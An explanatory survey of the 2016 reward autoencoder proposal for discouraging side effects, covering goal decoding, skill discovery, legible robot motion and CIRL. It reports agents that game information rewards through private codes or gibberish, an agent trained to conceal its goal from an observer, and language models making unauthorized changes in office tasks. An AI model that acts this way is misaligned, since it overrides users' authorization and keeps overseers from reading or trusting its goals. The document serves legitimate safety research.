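# The reward autoencoder: rewarding AI agents for readable goals to discourage side effects

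## What was proposed in 2016, and the problem it answers

The reward autoencoder is a proposal to discourage side effects by training artificial agents so that an observer can work out their goals from their behavior. An agent that disturbs its surroundings while doing a job may be harder to read than one that only does the job, and if so, training for readability would also discourage the disturbance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, describes the proposal in three sentences. The paper is about accidents in machine learning, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design.

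### Learning from reward

The proposal concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent, such as a robot or a program in a simulated world, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The rule that assigns these numbers is the reward function. According to the robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent", so changing the reward function changes the agent's goal.

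A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the agent produces when it follows its policy through one episode. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the standard formula for the return, or total score, of a trajectory τ:

G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Anything that doesn't change the return doesn't affect what the agent learns.

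### The robot and the vase

Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that is meant to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward function rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and the reward function ignores the vase. The robot has learned as intended, but the designer left too much out of the reward function. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective covering only one part of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" toward the rest, and then even a tiny advantage for the task is enough to justify serious damage. A side effect, in this sense, is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the reward function does not score.

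In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built a very small working version of this problem. An agent on a grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses one point per step, and a box blocks the direct route. Pushing the box down puts it in a corner, where it stays permanently. Pushing it sideways takes longer, but the agent can still move it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, lists the scores as 45 for pushing the box down and 43 for pushing it sideways. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts ten points if the box is in a corner, so pushing it down scores 35 and pushing it sideways still scores 43. Leike and colleagues ran two standard learning algorithms on their environments and found that both learned to collect the visible reward well but did poorly on hidden scores of this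 kind.

A penalty for breaking the vase would protect the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or gouge the wall, and somebody would have to think of each of these in advance. Leike and colleagues call such lists "labor-intensive and brittle". *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) adds that patching the reward function by hand does nothing about effects that the designer neither foresaw nor observed. In one real case, described by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The problem came to light only after the machines went into use in Asia. The aim, as OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) set out when the paper appeared, was therefore a robot that moves an object without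 breaking anything and without a separate penalty for every possible kind of breakage.

Amodei and colleagues had two reasons to hope for a general remedy. First, side effects are similar across tasks. For example, knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning. Second, people have mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better.

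Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described the paper's problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. By 2026, side effects had become measurable in ordinary office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of eleven language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with an explicit list of the changes the user had authorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this comes from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any change as a violation unless the model first asks what the user meant. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate in successful runs was 4.1%. Several of the eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, have since been replaced by newer ones.

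### Five approaches

Amodei and colleagues sketch five general approaches to avoiding side effects. An impact penalty lowers the reward according to how much the agent changes its environment, for instance compared with what would have happened if it had stood still. A learned penalty works the same way, but its measure of impact is learned by training on many different tasks. An influence penalty discourages the agent from getting into positions where it could easily do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Reward uncertainty leaves the agent unsure what its reward function is, with a prior belief that random changes are probably bad, so it has a reason to keep its effects small. The fifth category is multi-agent approaches, which includes the reward autoencoder.

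*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method based on reward uncertainty. The agent treats the reward function it was given as evidence about what the designer wanted, and plans cautiously where that evidence is lacking.

The discussion of influence contains a warning that is also relevant to the reward autoencoder. One candidate measure of influence is based on mutual information, which is how much observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Amodei and colleagues point out that a button cutting the power to a million houses counts for only one bit on this measure, since the agent can only press it or not. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the measure reaches its maximum even though nothing of consequence happens. The amount of information can therefore be a poor guide to the amount of damage, and the reward autoencoder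 relies on limiting information to control damage.

### Why the proposal sits under "multi-agent"

Under the multi-agent heading, Amodei and colleagues question whether side effects are the right target. They treat avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no say in a decision. They write, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." A crude impact penalty would still count against a robot that, without being asked, waters a drooping plant on its way across the room. The aim is to avoid changes that harm someone's interests, and judging which ones do requires some understanding of other agents, especially people.

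Their first suggestion is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a robot helps a human toward goals that only the human knows at the start. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) later built on the remark about externalities by adding to the agent's reward a weighted estimate of how well others would fare in the environment the agent leaves behind.

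In both cases the agent has to model other people. With the reward autoencoder, somebody else models the agent. It belongs under the heading because it involves a second party, but that party's interests appear nowhere in the three sentences, and an observer can infer a robot's goal perfectly and still object to it.

### The three sentences

Amodei and colleagues aim for "goal transparency", meaning that an external observer should easily be able to infer what the agent is trying to do from its behavior. This differs from what machine learning researchers usually mean by transparency, which involves looking inside a system to see how it works. A robot controlled by an incomprehensible neural network could still make its goal obvious by the way it moves toward the box.

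Amodei and colleagues interpret the agent's actions as an encoding of its reward function, and suggest using standard autoencoding techniques to ensure that a decoder can recover that function accurately. An ordinary autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) describes an encoder g that turns the input x into a code h = g(x), and a decoder f that turns the code into a reconstruction f(h). Training adjusts both functions to make the average difference between x and f(g(x)) as small as possible. If the code could be any size, the network could simply copy the input, so designers usually make the code much smaller than the input so that it keeps only the most important information. Michelucci demonstrates this with handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. A code of 16 numbers gives reconstructions that a person can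 almost always recognize, but a code of 8 numbers is too small, and the network reconstructs a 4 as a 9.

The parts correspond as follows.

| Part | Autoencoder for images | Reward autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An image | The agent's reward function |
| Encoder | First half of the network | The agent, following its policy |
| Code | A short list of numbers | The agent's behavior |
| Decoder | Second half of the network | The observer |
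| Reconstruction | A redrawn image | The observer's estimate of the reward function |

Reconstructing a 4 as a 9 corresponds to the observer concluding that the robot was clearing the floor when it was moving a box. The analogy is loose in one respect, because an image's code can take any form the decoder can use, whereas the agent's code consists of actions that affect a room, and those actions must also earn its ordinary reward. The analogy also implies that the reward function has to vary, though Amodei and colleagues do not spell this out. If the robot only ever moved boxes, the observer could identify its goal correctly without watching, whatever happened to the vase. Training would therefore have to give the agent different goals in different episodes and ask the observer to tell them apart.

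In the third sentence, Amodei and colleagues connect this to safety, writing that actions with lots of side effects "might be more difficult to decode uniquely to their original ...". This is presumably because side effects make more than one goal plausible. An observer who does not know the robot's goal has one likely explanation if it carries the box around the vase, but several if it smashes the vase, soaks the carpet and then delivers the box. Bad decoding lowers the agent's training score, so the agent learns to avoid such episodes.

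Amodei and colleagues call this effect "implicit regularization". Regularization is an extra pressure during training that favors some solutions over others, and here it is implicit because the objective contains no term for vases or for change of any kind. The idea is attractive because a reward autoencoder, unlike an impact penalty, would need no definition of change. Amodei and colleagues note that this definition could determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. But the third sentence is a conjecture without a supporting argument or example, and a robot that breaks the vase while moving in a straight line to the far wall may make its goal just as clear as one that avoids it.

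### What remained open

Amodei and colleagues do not say who the observer is. A second neural network trained alongside the agent can learn to infer the agent's goal from whatever habits it develops, including habits that mean nothing to a person. A human observer, by contrast, already has expectations about what robots are for.

Nor do they specify which goals the observer considers possible. If the only candidates are moving the box and sweeping the floor, the observer can infer the goal from nearly any competent behavior, even if the agent breaks the vase. If "break the vase" is also a candidate, the breakage makes the goal harder to infer. If the candidates include every reward function that someone could write down, the observer can't narrow them to one from a single trajectory.

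What the observer sees also matters. The proposal refers to actions, and someone who watches the robot's every movement may guess its goal within seconds. Someone who comes in afterward sees only a box against the wall and a broken vase, and has to guess which was the goal. Side effects would affect this second person's guess much more.

Finally, the proposal leaves open how much weight decoding should have relative to the task, which any formal version of the objective has to fix. If the weight is small, the robot still breaks the vase to save a second, and if it is very large, the robot may earn more reward by signaling its goal than by getting the box across the room.

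Amodei and colleagues described their suggestions on side effects as "preliminary ideas that have not been fully fleshed out". In a footnote, they credit the reward autoencoder to Greg Wayne, a machine learning researcher.

They suggested an experiment for testing side-effect methods in general. An agent would get a simple goal, such as moving a block, in a toy environment full of obstacles such as vases. The experimenters would rearrange the obstacles at random in every episode, so that the agent couldn't memorize one safe path, and see whether it learned to avoid them without being told to. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a similar test on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to their neighbors. Their agent earns points for making or removing patterns in marked places. Fragile green patterns nearby serve as the vases. They carry no reward,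 and the testers separately measure how much the agent has disrupted them. Agents trained on reward alone did the task well but tended to cause large side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later avoided many such effects in large random environments of the same type by penalizing changes in the agent's ability to pursue a randomly generated goal.

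To try a reward autoencoder on the vase experiment, researchers would have to give the agent several possible goals in the same room. Amodei and colleagues specify that the goal stays the same while the obstacles move, and with only one possible goal the observer has nothing to infer.

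## Training an agent so that its goal can be recovered

Amodei and colleagues describe the reward autoencoder in three sentences and give no formula, so any mathematical version is a reconstruction. The one below follows their description as closely as possible, using methods that researchers have since applied to similar problems.

### The objective

At the start of each episode, the trainer draws a goal g from the goal set, which lists the goals the agent might have and gives each a prior probability. Each goal is a reward function, for instance one that rewards moving the box or one that rewards sweeping the floor. The agent knows which goal it has and produces a trajectory τ. A decoder then receives the trajectory without the goal and gives every goal in the set a probability, written q(g | τ). Training searches for the policy and decoder that maximize

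J = E[G(τ, g)] + β E[log q(g | τ)]

Here G(τ, g) is the return of the trajectory when the goal is g, E means the average over many episodes, and β is the weight on decoding. The logarithm is zero if the decoder is certain of the true goal, and becomes more and more negative as the probability it gives that goal shrinks. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a goal from the goal set.
2. Let the agent act on that goal for one episode.
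3. Give the decoder the trajectory and adjust it so that it assigns the true goal a higher probability. The trainer knows which goal it drew, so this is ordinary supervised learning.
4. Reward the agent for the task, add β times the logarithm, and adjust its policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The decoder gradually learns how the agent behaves, while the agent learns to behave in ways the decoder can recognize. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes the same kind of loop for learning movement skills.

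The decoding term has a precise connection to mutual information. Let H(g) be the uncertainty about the goal before anyone watches the agent, and H(g | τ) the average uncertainty that remains afterward. The mutual information I(g; τ) is the difference between them. An ideal observer, who knew the policy and reasoned perfectly, would assign each goal its true probability p(g | τ), and no decoder can score better than that on average. Therefore

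I(g; τ) = H(g) + E[log p(g | τ)] ≥ H(g) + E[log q(g | τ)]

*Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) gives this derivation for skill labels and final states, and cites a 2004 paper by Barber and Agakov for the bound. If the distribution of goals is fixed, H(g) is constant, so raising the decoding term raises a lower bound on the mutual information. The distribution has to be fixed because an agent that could influence which goals it received could get a perfect decoding score by always ending up with the same one.

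For example, two equally likely goals carry one bit of uncertainty. A decoder that always gives the true goal a probability of 0.5 has learned nothing, so the bound is zero. At 0.9 the bound is about 0.85 bits, and at 0.99 it is about 0.99 bits. The agent therefore gets most of the reward by making its goal fairly clear, and gains very little by making it clearer.

A high bound guarantees that the trajectory contains information about the goal and that this particular decoder can extract it, but not that a person could.

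### VALOR: the same structure without a task

*Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced VALOR, a method that closely resembles this objective. In VALOR, a policy acts as the encoder and a neural network decodes its trajectories. The purpose was skill discovery, in which an agent with no task learns a range of distinct behaviors that might be useful later.

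At the start of each episode, the program draws a "context", such as a number from 1 to 64, and the agent chooses its actions based on it. The agent's reward is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the correct context, plus a bonus for varied actions to encourage exploration. Achiam and colleagues prove that this objective matches that of a variational autoencoder, a probabilistic form of autoencoder. The context corresponds to the input, the trajectory to the code, and the policy and environment together to the encoder.

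Replacing VALOR's context with a reward function and adding the task reward would give the reward autoencoder. But contexts, unlike reward functions, are arbitrary labels with no meaning before training. Context number 7 might come to stand for walking in a circle, but it could just as well have come to stand for any other behavior. Dario Amodei is an author of both papers, but the VALOR paper doesn't cite the 2016 one, so the evidence supports only a resemblance between the two ideas.

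VALOR worked well with simple bodies. A simulated ant and a two-legged "cheetah" learned to move at various speeds and in various directions. A simulated hand learned to point and to bring its thumb and forefinger together, but also learned poses that would hurt a real hand. The "toddler", a humanoid body with 335 state variables, did much worse. After 15,000 rounds of training it had learned 40 behaviors, which Achiam and colleagues call "extremely unnatural". They say that the movements people consider natural are a tiny fraction of what such a body can do, and the objective does not favor them.

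Achiam and colleagues also found that agents in complex environments encode the context "in trivial ways", by dividing up a narrow region of the state space among the contexts. For example, a toddler could lean one degree to the left for context 1 and two degrees for context 2. The decoder would tell the two apart perfectly, but a person wouldn't notice the difference. Earlier experiments had given Achiam and colleagues the impression that a more powerful decoder more easily picks up differences too small for people to detect. They report this as an intuition, without a measured comparison, but it would be a problem for the reward autoencoder, because its designer would want an accurate decoder.

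Such an arrangement is a private code, a regularity that the decoder has learned to read but an outsider would miss. The agent and the decoder train toward the same score, so the objective does not discourage private codes.

Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, found a cruder version of this when they reimplemented DIAYN, a related method that decodes the label from each state separately. They judged none of the cheetah's 50 learned skills to be meaningful. The agent held still poses for whole episodes, sometimes lying on its back, yet the decoder's low error suggested that training had succeeded. The method did better with a one-legged hopper, whose episodes ended when it fell. Falling left the hopper in much the same state whatever the label, so it had to stay upright for the decoder to tell the labels apart.

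A task reward would rule out some of this, because a robot that has to deliver a box can't spend the episode on its back. But there are usually many ways to deliver a box for almost the same reward, and the agent can signal its goal by which one it chooses. It might tilt the box slightly when the destination is the east wall. It might also break the vase whenever its goal is to move the box and leave the vase intact whenever its goal is to sweep. A decoder trained alongside this agent would treat a broken vase as strong evidence that the goal is to move the box.

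Božić and colleagues review a calculation by Campos and colleagues in which a familiar state that the decoder links to one of N equally likely labels earns a reward of log N, while a state new to the decoder earns zero. An agent trained this way tends to stay in familiar states. Early in training, this might discourage it from breaking the vase, but only until the decoder has been trained on enough breakages to associate them with a goal.

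### Actions or states

The designer also has to choose what the decoder receives. Amodei and colleagues describe the agent's actions as the code. But if the decoder receives the actions themselves, the agent can signal its goal without affecting anything, for instance through a pattern of tiny motor commands that cancel out. This would be harmless, but a person in the room would learn nothing about the goal from it.

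For this reason, VALOR hides the agent's actions from its decoder, which receives only the changes between 11 observations spaced evenly through the episode. An agent that holds a different still pose for each context therefore gives the decoder identical input every time. Achiam and colleagues write that hiding actions forces the agent "to manipulate the environment to communicate with the decoder". This suited them because they wanted interesting behavior, but it is an odd thing to reward when the aim is to keep an agent from breaking a vase.

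Training an agent so that its goal can be recovered also conflicts with the influence penalty in the 2016 paper. Amodei and colleagues consider penalizing empowerment, the maximum possible mutual information between an agent's potential future actions and its potential future state. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and a key would give it more. Božić and colleagues analyze VALOR and DIAYN as modified versions of *maximizing* empowerment. A decoder that receives only states needs the agent to have some empowerment in order to recover its goal. An observer needs three bits of information to identify one of eight equally likely goals. If the agent's actions can lead to only four distinguishable final states, an observer who sees only the final state can get at most two bits.

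The two ideas are compatible in principle. Bits measure how many outcomes can be told apart, regardless of the damage they do, so a robot could signal eight goals by parking in eight different places. But a designer who used both ideas would be rewarding one quantity and penalizing a closely related one.

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested more directly whether decodable skills leave the surroundings alone. In one of their grid worlds, an agent collects resources near three plants, which it destroys if it walks over them. The researchers first trained skills with decoding rewards, then had the agent combine those skills for a task whose reward ignored the plants. Agents whose skills were trained without a penalty for side effects destroyed plants while maximizing that reward. Agents avoided the damage when training also penalized each skill for changing anything other than its target. In another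 grid world, where the agent tracks mud around, setting the penalty to zero made the real task impossible.

An earlier method, DUSDi, relied on information alone. It trained each skill so that the parts of the environment the skill was not meant to control revealed as little as possible about which skill was running. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that a robot arm could satisfy this by knocking over a cup of coffee with every skill, since the fallen cup would then not help identify the skill.

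### Rewarding information without a decoder

A designer who uses a learned decoder commits to one particular observer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* by directly rewarding the agent for the information its behavior gives about the goal. Their agent, Alice, knows the goal, and a second agent, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. Alice trains alone, with no model of Bob.

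The method compares two policies. One is Alice's policy for her actual goal, π_g. The other, π₀, is the average of her policies over all the goals she might have had, and describes how she would seem to act to someone who didn't know which goal it was. At each step her reward is

r̃ = r + β KL[π_g(a | s) ‖ π₀(a | s)]

where r is the task reward and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If Alice would do the same thing whatever her goal, the divergence is zero. If there are two equally likely goals and she always goes left for one and right for the other, it is one bit. The bonus counts toward her long-term return, so she also learns to head for places where her later actions will be revealing.

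This version assumes that Bob can see Alice's actions, which is unrealistic if the actions are, say, torques on a robot's joints. Strouse and colleagues therefore also give a version based on states, which requires Alice to count how often she visits each state under each goal.

Strouse and colleagues first tested Alice on a 5×5 grid with a goal in the top left or top right corner. With a positive β, she usually moved sideways first, revealing the goal with her first step. With a negative β, she went up as far as she could before turning. Both routes were equally short, so she lost no reward by taking either. They then froze Alice's policy and trained Bob to watch her and reach the same goal. He took about 30% longer when Alice hid the goal than when she showed it. When Alice was trained without the information term, his time was in between, closer to his time when she showed the goal.

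In the second test, Alice had to give up some reward to hide her goal. She and Bob each needed a key to open the correct one of two doors, and she could choose between a nearby key for that door and a more distant master key that fitted both. With a positive β, which trained her to reveal her goal, or with none, she took the nearby key, and Bob beat or tied her nearly every time. With a negative β, which trained her to conceal it, she learned to go for the master key in about half of the training runs, and a Bob trained on those Alices beat or tied them much less than half the time.

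Bob is a neural network trained on Alice's behavior, and the results use the best of ten Bobs for each Alice, so he had ample opportunity to learn her conventions, some of which could be arbitrary. For example, Strouse and colleagues mention that the openly signaling Alice may also go up, as long as she does so for only one of the two goals. Going up then means "left corner" or "right corner" purely by convention.

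They acknowledge that Bob may be unable to decode all the information Alice makes available, for instance because he has limited computing resources. Their measures are upper bounds on what an observer can infer. A learned decoder provides a lower bound on the same information, and a human observer could infer much less than either bound. Some robotics researchers instead start from an explicit model of how people infer goals.

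### Private codes in recent work

Private codes were still a problem in 2026. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to perform 100 distinguishable skills. When one decoder received the full description of the robot's motion, the reward rose fastest, but most of the skills were standing still in different poses. The skills covered 22.2% of the measured range of velocities and body orientations. Coverage was 42.9% with a decoder that received only velocities, and 58.7% with three decoders that each received a different part of the description. The measure leaves out joint positions, so varied standing poses add little to it. Still, giving the decoder more information had made it easier for the robot to earn reward without moving.

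Language models can develop private codes too. In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three small open-weight models math problems with a strategy number attached. They rewarded the models for correct answers, plus a weighted measure of how much the text depended on the number. Like the reward autoencoder, this combines a task reward with an information reward. It improved results most when Qwen 2.5, given five attempts per problem, solved 93.0% of the test problems, compared with 89.8% after training on correctness alone. But the strategies tended to differ in formatting or phrasing. One Qwen model distinguished some of its strategies by answering in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax. A common cause of failed runs was that the model maximized the information reward by writing different kinds of "gibberish".

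In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the effect of the information weight could also depend heavily on the learning rate. At a low learning rate, raising the weight from 1 to 5 lowered the Llama model's accuracy during training only from 68.7% to 67.3%. At three times that learning rate, the same change lowered it from 74.7% to 1.0%. The researchers also tried measuring differences in meaning instead of wording, but this often made training unstable and left some strategies incoherent or repetitive.

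*SCALAR* (2026) identifies a general reason for such results. Once the decoder separates the skills perfectly, the objective saturates, and the agent gets no further reward for making them differ in ways that people would notice.

One remedy is to let people define the categories. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) train a decoder on human labels such as "running" or "jumping", with an extra label for irrelevant behavior. They assign each skill one of the relevant categories in advance, and the agent earns reward when the decoder recognizes that category in its behavior. This is much closer to a reward autoencoder with a human observer, because the agent can no longer decide what its behavior means. However, most of the labels came from a simulated person. In the one test with real people, the researchers themselves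 supplied 400 labels in about 20 minutes, for a simple navigation task. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* instead first trains its encoder on a set of reference motions.

Other recent systems decode real instructions instead of arbitrary labels. *Iron* (2026) scores a virtual agent's actions by how well the intent inferred from them matches the user's instruction. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026) rewards a search agent when the user's question can be reconstructed from its trajectory, and describes an ideal trajectory as a "lossless encoding" of the question. Both resemble the 2016 proposal in form, but they use reconstruction to judge how well the agent does its job. An agent that works in text can also easily cheat by copying the question into its first search query. Any method of this kind has to prevent that, or the reconstruction will succeed whatever the agent does next. *The Mirror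 Agent Model* (2026) instead penalizes actions that would be likely under the other policies an observer is considering.

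## How observers read goals: legible robot motion and CIRL

An agent can develop a private code only with a decoder that learns the agent's habits. If the designer fixes the decoder in advance, using a model of how people infer goals, the agent gets no reward for signals that the model ignores. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa developed such a model in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), three years before the reward autoencoder, for robots that work next to people. Someone clearing a table with a robot, for example, needs to see early which object the robot is reaching for, so they can take the other one.

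### Legibility and predictability

Dragan and colleagues distinguish legible robot motion from predictable robot motion. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Roboticists had often assumed that predictable motion would also make a robot's intentions clear. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate the difference with handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly for others, but in a diary they use their usual scrawl, which anyone who knows them would predict.

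Both definitions rely on a principle from developmental psychology, that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. A cost function C defines what counts as efficient, for instance the length of the path. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost. To infer an unknown goal, the observer reasons backward with Bayes' rule, which combines the prior probability of each goal with how well that goal explains the motion so far. If the robot started at s₀ and is now at sₜ, then

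P(g | τ₀:ₜ) ∝ P(g) · exp(−C(τ₀:ₜ) − V_g(sₜ)) / exp(−V_g(s₀))

Here P(g) is the prior probability of goal g, C(τ₀:ₜ) is the cost of the motion so far, and V_g(s) is the lowest possible cost of reaching g from s. The fraction compares the lowest-cost route to g that begins with the observed motion to the lowest-cost route to g overall. A bigger detour makes the goal less likely, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

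The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, g*, over the duration T of the motion:

Legibility(τ) = ∫ P(g* | τ₀:ₜ) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) favors early moments. In Dragan and Srinivasa's example, f(t) = T − t, the first half of the motion carries three quarters of the weight. The decoding term in the reward autoencoder's objective, as reconstructed above, scores the decoder only once, after it has seen the whole trajectory. By then the robot has its hand on the object, so almost any motion would have revealed the goal.

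### Reaching for one of two objects

Suppose two objects lie four units ahead of a robot's hand, one a unit to the left and the other a unit to the right. The robot wants the one on the right, but the observer thinks both are equally likely to be the goal. The penalty for a path is its length.

If the hand goes straight for the right object, then after one unit of travel it is 3.12 units from that object and 3.27 from the left one. The observer gives the right object a probability of only 54%. If the hand first moves one unit sideways, the distances are 4.00 and 4.47, and the probability is 62%. The straight path is predictable but leaves the goal ambiguous. The exaggerated sideways path is more legible but less efficient, since it is 5 units long instead of 4.12.

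Dragan and Srinivasa's optimizer produces the exaggeration without being explicitly programmed to. It starts from the straight path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score, which bends the path away from the other object. The path has to bend more when the objects are closer together. If there is an object on each side of the target, the straight path is already the most legible, because bending either way would suggest that the robot is heading for a neighboring object.

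However, the formula ignores how strange the motion has been so far. The cost of that motion is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the observer compares goals, and the probabilities of the listed goals still add up to one. Dragan and Srinivasa prove in *Generating Legible Motion* that in some two-object cases, with a cost based on squared speed, bending the path further always raises the score. A real person would at some point decide that the robot was malfunctioning or doing something else entirely. A fixed model of the observer removes the incentive for private codes, but the agent can exploit any mistakes in that model. The paper's remedy is to cap the cost of the path, so that the robot can exaggerate only while the model still roughly matches how people judge motion.

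### Tests with people

In the 2013 experiments, which Dragan and Srinivasa report in detail, 432 people recruited online watched slowed-down videos of a reach toward one of two objects close together. The reacher was a simulated dot, a two-armed robot named HERB, or a human whose head was out of the frame. Some participants drew the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. On average, they rated the predictable motion 0.8 points higher than the legible motion. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored zero for a wrong answer, and earlier right answers scored more. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible motion and 5.73 for the predictable motion, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Both differences between the motions were statistically significant, but the effects were small.

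People did not find HERB's straight reach more predictable. When the researchers asked five other people how they expected HERB to move, each gave a different answer. One thought the hand was so big that it would have to come from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected HERB to push against that object for support. A designer who uses a single model of the observer therefore has to choose whose expectations to match.

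A second experiment tested how far the robot should exaggerate its motion. Dragan and Srinivasa showed each of 297 people one of seven paths, ranging from a straight one to one with a cost limit of 320. Legibility peaked at a limit of 40. To their surprise, it did not fall significantly at higher limits, but people who saw the most extreme path either guessed at once or waited until the end. They then showed 90 people only the first half of a path and asked them to guess the robot's goal. Confidence and accuracy were higher at 40 than for the straight path or the most extreme one. People who saw the most extreme path were also more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object.

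*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea by having 18 people each fill tea orders with a physical robot, HERB. The robot reached for a colored cup, and the participant had to work out which one and collect ingredients from bins of the same color. Each participant worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional", which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. When the candidate cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. The whole order did not take significantly less time, partly because some people looked back at the robot to check their guess. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. When the cups were far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well.

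People also saw intentions that weren't there. The functional motion came from a planner that searches at random, and the researchers chose its least legible paths. Yet one participant said the robot "tricked me", and others thought it was searching or playing. Such observers will infer a goal even when the motion contains little information about one.

In the decisive trials of all these studies, people chose between two candidate objects. The results support the claim that a robot can make such a choice clearer, but they provide much less evidence about whether someone could identify one reward function among many.

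### Teams, partial views and standard planners

More recent work has extended legibility beyond reaching movements, mostly in simulation. The four examples below all measured it with a modeled observer.

In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) used a method close to the reward autoencoder. Each possible goal is a reward function, and the agent's training reward is the probability that its action points to its own reward function rather than another. They paired a leader, who knew the order in which the team had to collect items of food, with a follower who had to infer each target by watching. With a legible leader, the follower identified each target between half a step and a full step sooner on grids of up to 8×8 cells, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger grids. The team also finished significantly sooner on five of the seven grid sizes. In a second task, two hunters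 chased seven prey. Legibility cut the average number of steps from about 113 to 90 on the smallest grid but made no difference on the two larger ones, perhaps because signaling gave the prey time to cluster.

An agent's behavior depends on what the observer can see. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) placed an agent in a maze with three possible goals, where the observer could see only one row of cells. The agent went to the visible cell that best indicated its goal and returned to it several times before moving on, although the extra visits did nothing for the task. For the left-hand goal, its total penalty for travel and for the observer's uncertainty was 3.59, compared with 4.12 for the best policy that ignored the observer.

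Legibility also depends on who is watching. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) planned paths for a robot that should reveal its goal to friendly observers but not to others, each with a limited view. When the views partly overlapped, the friendly observer's legibility score rose from 0.438 on a straight path to about 0.54, and the other observer's score fell. When one view lay entirely inside the other, the robot could not achieve both aims, and the friendly observer's score fell below that of the straight path.

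*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) applies the idea to plans made of discrete steps, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. For each problem, a standard planner produced up to 200 different plans for the same goal, and the researchers picked the plan that best let a modeled observer infer that goal. Across nine kinds of problem, this raised legibility by a factor of 1.54 on average but made the plans 2.09 times as long. In the blocks problems, some plans were about six times as long as necessary, because repeating a loop of actions kept raising the score. With a moderate penalty for length, legibility rose by a factor of only 1.16, and with a strong penalty the gain almost disappeared.

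### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In CIRL, which Amodei and colleagues suggest alongside the reward autoencoder, information about the goal flows the other way, from the human to the robot.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's reward function from their behavior. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two problems with using it to give robots the right goals. First, a robot that adopts the reward function it learns from watching someone make coffee will try to get coffee for itself, when it should bring coffee to that person. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare beans are or what to do when something goes wrong.

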